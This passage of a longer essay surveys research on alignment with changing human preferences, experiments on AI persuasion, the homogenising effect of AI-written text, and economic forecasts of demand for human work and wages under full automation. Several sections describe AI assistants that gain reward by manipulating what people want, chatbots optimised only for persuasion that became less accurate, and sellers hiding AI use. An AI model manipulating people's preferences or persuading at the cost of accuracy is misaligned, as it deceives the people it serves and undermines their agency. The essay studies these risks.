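*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason, and people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they make choices. Someone who has ordered salad for a month may be dieting, saving money or keeping a vegetarian friend company, and each reason suggests a different dinner on vacation. Some values also can't be put on a single scale. A person deciding whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither option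 and still not consider them equally good. A machine that gives every option a number has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, which misrepresents that person's view.

Tan and colleagues would instead judge an AI assistant by the standards of its role, much as people judge a doctor. A good assistant admits what it doesn't know, leaves hard choices to the person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They think society should settle these standards collectively.

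Russell could reply that a richer model of preferences can include reasons and undecided choices. That answers part of the objection, but a more detailed account of what Alice wants today doesn't settle how a machine should treat what she will want tomorrow. The ideal of a good assistant has the same gap, since avoiding manipulation requires knowing which changes of mind count as manipulated.

### When a machine can change what people want

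*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes up the problem that Russell, one of the coauthors, had left open. In its example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

They score what a machine does over *H* steps as

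$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

*R* is the person's rating of each step, in which the machine takes action *a* and the situation changes from *s*<sub>t</sub> to *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. θ is the state of mind from which the person rates it, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If that state of mind can change, somebody has to choose which θ to use for the ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows why this choice matters. While Alice worries about her health, she rates a healthy dinner 6 and a burger 2. If she stopped worrying, she would rate them 1 and 9. An assistant serving her two dinners can serve healthy food both times, or it can serve burgers both times and use the first dinner to soothe her worries so that she enjoys the second.

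| What the assistant does | Score by what she wanted before | Score by what she wants afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the diet | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Serves burgers and soothes her worries | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If an assistant is judged by what Alice wants afterward, it gains 6 points by changing what she wants, and she will sincerely say she is satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter.

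Judging the assistant by Alice's earlier preferences removes its reward for soothing her. But suppose a doctor tells her after the first dinner that her health problem is gone, and she now wants a burger. Her old ratings still give the burger 2 and the healthy dinner 6, so the assistant refuses to order the burger. If Alice could order for herself, the assistant would gain by reviving her fears about her health so that she chooses the healthy dinner. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

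Her ratings change in exactly the same way in both cases. Most people would accept the doctor's influence and object to the assistant's because of how each change came about, which the ratings don't record. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a measure of how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish respect for people's agency from success at shaping what they want.

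### Other ways to judge the machine

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. They find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious to be of much use. Applied to Alice, the other six work as follows:

| Judge the assistant by | Advantage | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants at each dinner | Every moment counts for the person living it | Soothing loses 11 to 12 over two dinners but wins 20 to 18 over three |
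| The next dinner only | Long campaigns to change her don't pay | It ignores slow harm, such as clickbait that pleases now and costs trust later |
| What she would have come to want without the assistant | It allows for the doctor's news and gives soothing no credit | It gives no credit for good influence either, such as a teacher's |
| What she wants at each dinner, with any influence on her wants forbidden | It rules out manipulation | It rules out most other help too |
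| What she would want on reflection | It can overrule a want that rests on a mistake | Somebody has to decide what reflection would conclude |
| Every version of her, each with a veto | No version ends up worse off | Often the assistant may do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues propose vetoes that let the assistant influence Alice only if every state of mind she could end up in rates the result at least as highly as life without the assistant. Suppose that on her own she would eat pasta, which she rates 5 whether or not she is worried. The unworried Alice vetoes the healthy dinner, and the worried Alice vetoes the burger. Serving one of each also fails, because the worried Alice rates the two dinners 8 in total, less than the 10 she gives two plates of pasta.

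Judging a change in someone's preferences by reflective endorsement, as in Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", works best when the change comes from learning something. A better-informed Alice would agree with the doctor. But Tan and colleagues point out that some changes don't make anyone better informed. If a man takes up opera to learn to love it, and succeeds, his tastes have changed, but his later self may not be a more rational judge in any sense. Asking people after the change doesn't solve this, because Alice would endorse the soothing once it had worked on her.

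A machine can also destroy the preference it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, but when he becomes a poet, he can't stand the life. If the assistant continues to serve his original ambition, it will keep urging him to write even though he is miserable.

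Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But a friend who tries to change someone's mind has limited skill and time, and competes with other friends. A superintelligent assistant might have none of these limits.

### Shared stories and machine persuasion

Groups, like individuals, often justify what they want with narratives, the shared stories they tell about themselves. A port town that remembers how its dockworkers taught one another to read has a reason to choose the library. A machine could change the vote without tampering with the ballots if it persuaded enough residents that theirs had always been a town of swimmers.

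Experiments on persuasion have mostly measured a person's opinion of a single policy, which is narrower than their preferences and narratives. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it in writing with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations moved people's ratings 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model.

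Models shifted opinion most when told to offer facts and evidence, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

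In one part of the 2025 study, the chatbot resembled the assistant that gains by changing what Alice wants. The researchers trained a reward model to score possible replies only on how far they were predicted to shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Across the two freely available models that used this method, the share of accurate claims fell by about 2 percentage points.

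A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies, typically for 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

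| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves, been paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterward, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

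The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they received barely correlated with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

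In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The stakes were small, but the result shows that the machine's advantage can extend from opinions to actions.

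### Machine-written text and the range of views

People also absorb stories from what they read, and machines now write a good deal of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages accessible to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran recent articles through a detection program, which flagged 9.1 percent as at least partly AI-written. Both figures include text that a person wrote and a machine revised. They also count pages and articles, not readers, so they are only weak evidence of how much machine-written text the average person reads.

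A machine can influence people more directly when it helps them write. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who wrote argumentative essays with an AI model used a narrower range of words and ideas than those who wrote without one, and their essays were more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI help made writing more uniform and influenced the views and judgments people expressed. Earlier research it cites found that texts converge in style even when writers use models from different companies, so competition between AI companies may not preserve variety. It also cites a finding that students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to what the AI produced, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale.

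Shared stories depend on differences between groups. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites work in which AI suggestions reduced these differences by pulling culturally distinct ways of writing toward the styles that the model represents most strongly. It notes that in most such research, people stayed in charge of the text and took suggestions from AI. The effect could be larger now that systems can write most of a piece themselves.

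People can accept a sentence from a machine without believing it. A resident may let an AI assistant finish her letter about the library without changing her mind, but her neighbors will take the letter as her opinion. A machine built on Russell's third principle would do the same, since it learns what people want from what they do, including what they write. The more of that writing comes from machines, the more such a system would attribute its own habits to people.

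### How much lasting influence to expect

The experiments may overstate how much influence lasts. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversation, and 2,782 rated the policies again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

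One conversation therefore has little lasting effect. An assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to influence them, but whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is still unknown. Larger models may not be much more persuasive because of their size alone. The 2025 study estimated that a model trained with ten times as much compute would move people by only 1.6 points more. Training methods mattered more, with a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. These estimates come from short chats with models far below superintelligence, and psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded might reduce the gains further.

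People can also choose their sources. Participants in these studies were paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about rail policy unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. But they also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Choosing sources protects people better from a stranger's chatbot than from their own assistant, which they have already chosen and may have little reason to question.

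A third reply is that AI can free people from false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but also one in which AI convinced people of such theories. In their own study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Listeners could hardly tell the difference, so whether persuasion leaves them better informed depends mostly on the people who build and instruct the AI.

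### Evidence that a preference or story is still one's own

The origin of a preference doesn't determine whether it is someone's own. People get their wants from parents, friends and books, and anyone who gave up every want that someone else suggested would have few left.

Whether a person responds to reasons is a better sign of whether an opinion is their own. If people form an opinion by weighing what they hear, true claims should move them more than false ones, and they should move back when they learn that a claim was false. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, which is evidence against the opinions formed there being people's own. To test whether people move back, researchers could tell participants afterward which claims were false and ask them to rate the policy again.

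People can also judge how their wants change. Carroll and colleagues suggest including such judgments in a model of preferences, though their own formulas leave them out. Alice could say in advance that she would accept a change of mind caused by a doctor's news but not one caused by an assistant trying to raise its score. Her dinner ratings could not distinguish the two. If she later sees a record of what the assistant did and still wants the burger, there is more reason to think the want is hers. Neither the earlier judgment nor the later one is enough alone. A girl raised in a strict sect might reject in advance every influence that could lead her out of it. A skillful manipulator could also get people to approve afterward of its methods as well as its conclusions.

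A randomized trial could measure how much AI assistants shape people's opinions. Researchers could give similar people assistants with different leanings for a year, and leave some people without one. If each group's opinions ended up close to its assistant's leanings, that would suggest the assistant had shaped them more than the people had. Researchers could then take the assistants away and see which opinions lasted, although a lasting opinion might be a habit picked up from the assistant.

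To test whether shared stories stay a community's own, researchers would have to compare groups. If they do, a port town and a mining town that use the same model for ten years should still give different accounts of their pasts, and residents should still argue about those accounts and sometimes revise them. A convincing study would also need similar towns that use little AI. Archives preserve what people wrote before chatbots became common in late 2022, but towns without much machine-written text will be harder to find each year.

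## Demand for work because a human does it

People sometimes value a service partly because a human provides it. A mother may want a human teacher for her son even if a machine would teach him more algebra, and if enough parents share that preference, teachers can still earn a living. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, bases a forecast for the whole economy on such preferences. He expects spending and jobs to move toward the "relational sector" as machines take over other work. He uses the term for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, and includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy, tailors and live performers.

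His opening example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, then reversed course and hired more baristas, even though machines can make every drink it sells. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. But ceramic cups and better seats don't show demand for human workers, and the customers may have disliked understaffed cafés more than they disliked machines.

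### From cheap goods to human services

Farming is the precedent for Imas's argument. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Workers moved into those industries.

Cheaper goods change spending in two ways. Suppose a household spends 100 a week on 20 machine-made goods at 3 each and four hours of music lessons at 10 an hour. If automation halves the price of the goods, the same purchases cost 70, and lessons rise from 40 to 57 percent of the bill, although the household takes no more of them. This is a price effect. The household also has 30 left over. If it spends all of that on lessons, their share reaches 70 percent. If it spends all of it on goods, the share falls back to 40 percent. The income effect is what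 people do with the extra money, and Imas's forecast depends mainly on it.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated both effects from household data for the United States and India and from postwar data for 39 countries. They found that income effects explain most of the shifts between sectors within countries. Imas puts the share at over 75 percent.

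The estimate concerns the long move from farming to manufacturing to services. It doesn't show that people wanted humans to provide those services. Bank accounts and phone contracts are services, and few customers would pay extra to have a person run them.

Whether the relational sector grows depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity η is constant, relative prices stay fixed and income grows by a factor *g*, a sector that starts with a share *s* of spending ends with

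$$s' = s\,g^{\,\eta-1}$$

Suppose human services take 40 percent of spending and income rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

| Income elasticity | Spending on human services, before | After | Share of spending, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40 | 634 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 40 | 400 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 252 | 25% |

A small difference in income elasticity determines whether human services come to dominate the economy or shrink to a quarter of it. The formula can't hold indefinitely. At an elasticity of 1.2, human services would take up all spending once income had grown about 98-fold, so the elasticity would have to fall toward 1 before then.

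Imas's evidence for an elasticity above 1 comes from comparing households. In a 2022 US government survey, the richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labor to produce. But much of that labor happens out of customers' sight, in kitchens and back offices.

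The forecast covers only where spending and jobs will go in rich countries. Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, though he doesn't expect it to reach zero. He also accepts that a good deal of income may go to land, energy and compute.

### What the exclusion experiments measured

Imas thinks the elasticity is high because people want what others can't have. This desire is harder to satisfy than the desire for bread because it depends on comparison with other people.

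*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this wish in four experiments with real purchases. In three of them, participants named the most they would pay for an item, and a random draw then set the price. Anyone who had named more than the drawn price bought the item at that price. People do best to answer honestly under this rule, because they could miss a bargain by answering too low or overpay by answering too high.

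In the first experiment, 118 people considered a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to buy one. Those who kept the chance were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions without exclusion. In the fourth experiment, 100 people considered an art print online, and the median rose from $4 to $6 if only 60 of them would get the chance to buy. Imas's essay describes both results as roughly a doubling, but the second was a 50% increase.

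The third experiment, with 446 people, supports his explanation. When participants had reason to think that others wanted the print at least as much as they did, they offered 68 cents more for it if three other people might lose the chance to buy it than if only one might. When they knew that the others wanted it less, they did not offer more for the larger group.

None of these experiments compared human with machine work. A machine's owner could presumably also raise prices by turning customers away, and a house with a rare view satisfies the same wish with hardly any labor. To connect exclusivity with human work, Imas relies on a newer experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had reportedly contributed. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-generated print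 by only 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see AI work as reproducible no matter how few copies exist.

He described the result differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the value of the human-made print fell a lot if 500 copies existed, while the number of copies made no difference for the AI print. The essay doesn't give a sample size or margin of error. Both accounts could be right if the 21 percent was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

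We also can't learn much from the prints about most of the jobs Imas has in mind. A nurse looks after many patients in similar ways, and none of them is paying to be the only patient. Patients may still want a human nurse, but for reasons an experiment on exclusivity doesn't measure.

### Whether a human label raises the price

People often rate work lower if they think AI made it. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which participants considered art more skillful and valuable when it was labeled "human-made" than when the same pieces were labeled "AI-made." Work labeled as a human-AI collaboration fell in between. But according to another account from the school, participants did not value the same piece more highly when nothing mentioned AI. The premium may therefore come from the comparison with AI, which would make human work look more valuable as AI work spreads.

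In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They did not have to spend any money, and people may behave differently when they do.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this with real payments in three studies involving 1,025 people and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Human designers told an AI coding agent how to improve a plain black-and-white game, and could play the latest version before each of three rounds of changes. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers stated how much they would pay, up to $1, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

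In the study where the same people designed and bought games, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games designed by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's, although the professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents.

Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. In one version, the label added that the buyer's payment would go to the human designer, but that didn't help the human-designed games either. Most buyers had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8 percent of the games.

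This is stronger evidence than the survey because the buyers were spending money, but it doesn't rule out a premium. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on the labels' effect, so the study could have missed a modest premium. The human games were also made in collaboration with an AI, and the Columbia participants valued such collaborations less than purely human work. A one-minute game by a stranger also has little of the personal contact Imas expects people to pay for. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between producer and buyer might matter more than a label, and they are unsure whether their results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books.

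### New goods and machine customers

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that people will spend most of their extra money on one another. In the same interview, he and Patel imagined a Mongolian economist of about 1400 trying to predict the effects of automation. If the economist considered only the goods he knew, he might expect people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the share of income they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

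A comment below Imas's essay, evidently by Trammell, applies this to the household data. At any given time, rich people spend more than poor people on human performers and similar services, and this seems to have been true since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then and spend almost nothing on human performers. Comparing rich and poor households shows what people buy from today's range of goods, but AI will expand that range. We could not have predicted how an American with $40,000 spends it in 2026 from the spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income.

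In the earlier illustration, an elasticity of 1.2 could therefore be correct for today's goods and still give the wrong forecast. If new machine-made goods drew away half of what people would have spent on human services, those services' share of spending would end at 32 percent instead of 63, below the initial 40 percent.

Imas replies that industrialization displaced artisans when most households had little money and so bought the cheaper shirt or chair. Once such goods are cheap enough, he expects people to spend more on the human element. He also thinks singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. A doctor could leave every other task to machines and still have a relational job if patients paid extra for her to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Counting such jobs makes the relational sector much larger than the performing arts, but the objection about new goods remains. Imas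 concedes that the labor share could fall to zero if machine-made varieties multiply fast enough while human ones don't.

Trammell expects the effect of new goods to be stronger but says the opposite is possible. People might tire of machine-made goods so quickly that their total value shrinks even as their number grows. Patel's example is computing. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to research he attributes to the economist Chad Jones. AI may now be reversing this by creating new uses for computing. Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist.

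Patel's own objection is that people who hire one another as baristas and dancers also buy machine-made goods, while machines that build factories and do research don't buy coffee from a barista. Suppose people spend 60 cents of each dollar they earn on other people's services and 40 cents on automated goods. If the owner of a machine pays a masseur $1, the masseur pays 60 cents to a second person, who pays 36 cents to a third, and so on. In total, people earn $2.50 before all of the original dollar has gone to the machine economy. This outflow is harmless as long as the machines' owners keep spending their profits on human services.

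Patel doubts they will, because the richest people keep most of their wealth invested. Trammell adds that anyone who never tires of what machines can provide will save more than others, and could eventually own most of the wealth. In the past, heirs and foundations spent such fortunes, but an owner who lived forever, or a machine that owned itself, might never stop accumulating.

Imas answers that people usually want wealth partly so that others will admire them, and he points out that the great industrialists built libraries. He also expects owners to spend more once machines are so plentiful that further investment pays less. But if a few people with unusual preferences came to own nearly everything, he told Patel, "I have nothing to say about that." He sees no reason why an AI with wants of its own would prefer to deal with humans.

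Measurements could settle part of this dispute, but "we don't have any data," Imas said, including on how demand responds to prices. He wants researchers to ask people how much they would pay for a service done entirely by machines and for the same service with one task left to a person. Such studies could measure what the human part is worth today but, as Patel pointed out, not the demand for goods that nobody has invented yet.

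### Moral objections to automating particular jobs

People may want humans to keep doing a job even if they wouldn't pay extra for it. Simon Friis and James Riley studied objections to AI doing such work in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper whose abstract appears in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a US sample matched to the census, to separate objections to how well AI does a job from objections that would remain however well AI performed.

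A patient who distrusts a robot surgeon may change her mind when she sees its success rate, but a believer who thinks that only a person may hear confession has no reason to change his even if a machine gives better counsel. Only objections like the believer's could protect jobs from a superintelligent system. A summary by the HBS AI Institute concludes that better AI does not guarantee broader acceptance and advises companies to keep human contact in morally sensitive tasks.

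People who morally object to AI doing a job won't necessarily pay a human to do it. Someone may be appalled by an AI priest but never go to church. People may also object less when they would use the service themselves. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey on delegation, fewer than a third of the answers about emotional support ruled out AI entirely.

Moral objections protect jobs more reliably when they become law, for example as a rule that judges must be human. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because societies have often changed their political arrangements and more efficient arrangements tend to win. Moral views also change. Julia Willemyns notes in *At least you're likable* that many people in 19th-century America condemned life insurance for turning death into a commercial transaction. Objections to machine clergy or therapists could fade in the same way, although a religion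 that defines priests as human could keep that definition for as long as it has believers.

### When buyers can't detect an imitation

Buyers who want human work have to rely on their beliefs about its origin. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, was made by a human. The median participant got 60 percent right. Participants judged their favorite picture to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The link between liking a picture and thinking a person had made it was similar for AI and human pictures.

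In every group, from the strongest critics of AI art to its strongest supporters, between a third and two fifths of people chose as their favorite an AI-generated picture that they believed a person had made. The test can't show whether they liked the picture because they thought it was human-made, or the reverse. Either way, sellers of AI pictures can benefit from the preference for human work by not revealing that they used AI.

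Fakes could also drive human producers out of business, by the mechanism Akerlof described in the used-car market. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a vase by a human potter and 40 for an identical one by a machine, and the potter needs 80 to make a living. If a third of the vases sold as handmade are fakes, buyers who know this will pay 80 for one, which is just enough for her to continue. If half are fakes, they will pay only 70, and she has to stop. As potters leave, the share of fakes rises, until the price of a "handmade" vase falls to 40.

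Trusted certificates could prevent this. Imas and Madarász observe that a real diamond and a good fake look practically the same to other people, but only the real one gives its owner something others want and can't have. The premium can therefore survive even when nobody can see the difference, provided buyers can find out which one is real. For a vase, a certifier might have to watch the potter at work. Imas expects some new jobs to involve certifying where things come from.

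Work done in person needs less certification that a human did it. A patient can see that the nurse beside the bed is human, at least until robots look and feel like people. Online tutors and therapists are easier to imitate. So are writers, since readers already struggle to tell human text from machine text.

### How many people could live on it

According to Imas, education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. This count includes many people whose jobs involve little human contact. Hotels, for example, employ bookkeepers as well as receptionists, and guests are unlikely to pay extra for a human bookkeeper.

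Customers' time also limits how many people can do such work. If every adult worked 30 hours a week in one-to-one services, adults would also have to receive an average of 30 hours of service a week. Few people want that much tutoring, therapy and massage. Crafts have more room to grow because they take little of the buyer's time. A cabinetmaker can spend 30 hours on a desk that the customer orders in ten minutes.

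Performers and online personalities spend very little time per customer, so a few of them can serve everyone. Willemyns expects AI to make it cheap to produce things for small audiences, so that more niches can support themselves. But she thinks most of the attention within each niche may still go to the people at the top, and the tenth-best reviewer of fountain pens may have almost no audience. Care work is likely to spread income more widely, since even the best childcare worker can look after only a few children at once.

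Imas limits his forecast to rich countries, where people with rising incomes can pay for human services. Poorer countries have often grown by making goods for richer ones. If machines in rich countries take over that production, poorer countries could lose their export income before enough of their people can afford to hire one another.

### Being paid to be liked

If people earn their living from human contact, their income may depend on how much others like them. Willemyns examines this through "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, people rate every encounter from one to five stars. Their average rating determines their social and economic standing, and everyone becomes sickly sweet and dull.

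Willemyns thinks the dullness comes from a single status ranking. People compete for status mostly within their own field, chefs with other chefs rather than with senators, so a society with many fields could reward many kinds of personality. She accepts that people would become warmer and more attentive because these traits were rewarded, but points out that factory work made people punctual in much the same way. Social skill has long brought rewards, as with popularity among the Hadza hunter-gatherers and etiquette at the court of Louis XIV.

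She also considers whether such an economy would be fair. Social skills are roughly as heritable as intelligence, so rewarding charm might be no more arbitrary than rewarding cleverness. One commenter objects that schools can teach knowledge to large numbers of people, which helped some of them advance, and that it is much harder to imagine schools teaching charisma on that scale.

The comparison with punctuality also leaves out sincerity. A factory worker can arrive on time while hating the job, but customers who pay for warmth usually hope it is real, and paying gives them a reason to doubt it. Workers would have to appear fond of people even when they weren't. They might also lose customers because of their age, accent or looks, since people who care who provides a service may care about those things too. Imas and Madarász link the desire for exclusivity to discrimination.

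Willemyns takes some comfort in the fact that everyone already has the quality that would become valuable, being human. But if customers only need the provider to be human, competition among billions of people could keep pay low. If customers want someone unusually warm or charming, fewer people qualify, but they also have to compete with machines. A machine trained on human ratings can learn to seem warm, as the preference for AI advice in some blind tests suggests. The workers best placed to earn a good living are therefore those whom particular customers want for who they are, such as a teacher who has known a family for years. That advantage takes a long time to build and is hard to transfer to new customers.

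## Wages, ownership and the means to live

Few workers have customers who want them and nobody else. The rest would have to live on work that machines can also do, on property, or on payments from the state. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, calculates what work would pay once machines can do all of it. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing.

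### What a worker saves in compute

In Restrepo's model, the amount of any kind of work ω that gets done is

$$X(\omega)=L(\omega)+\frac{1}{\alpha(\omega)}\,Q(\omega)$$

*L* is the human labor that goes into a task and *Q* is the compute. α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of labor. If α is 5 for translating, 50 units of compute do as much translating as 10 people.

Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary.

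Suppose only people produced energy. Their number is fixed, so a shortage of energy would soon hold everything else back, and a unit of compute would be worth more in energy production than anywhere else. The same happens with every bottleneck, so as compute grows, the economy eventually uses it for all of them. People may still work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them. If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

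$$Y=A\Big(Q+\sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\Big)$$

*A* is the output that one unit of compute produces, and *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU(*s*), the "compute-equivalent units" of that skill, is the compute it takes to replace one of those people in the task where replacing them takes the most. A worker now adds exactly as much to output as that compute would, so a competitive market pays

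$$W(s)=A\times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

People in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than this, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

Suppose hardware that rents for $2 an hour can do everything a bookkeeper does, at her speed. No employer would gain by paying her more than $2 an hour, so her 2,000 hours a year are worth at most $4,000. If compute becomes scarce and the rent rises to $20, her work is worth up to $40,000. The higher rents for H100 chips that Patel pointed out would therefore help workers who compete with those chips. Better software has the opposite effect. If the rent stays at $2 but the same job takes a tenth of the hardware, her year is worth at most $400. In Restrepo's model, this decline ends because he assumes α settles at a value above zero.

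Labor's share of income approaches zero even if nobody's pay falls. In the hypothetical economy below, *A* is 1 and replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second. He puts all the world's computers at 10<sup>21</sup>, based on an estimate for early 2023, and the long-run ceiling on computing at 10<sup>54</sup>. By these numbers, the computers of 2023 matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the world's 8 billion. At the ceiling, people would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all computation.

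Machines would need 80,000 to 8 million times their 2023 computing capacity to match all human brains. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace reaching this point would take about 45 to 60 years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI models doubles every six months. If all computing grew that fast, it would take 8 to 12 years. Both calculations assume that replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs, and nobody knows whether that is true.

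Restrepo also considers machines that do scientific research. Technology then improves as compute grows, though more slowly if ideas get harder to find. In one version of his equations, a 10 percent rise in compute raises technology by 5 percent and output by 15 percent. Wages would also rise by 5 percent, because better technology makes each unit of compute, and so each worker, more productive, but the labor share would still fall toward zero.

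### Whether workers gain from full automation

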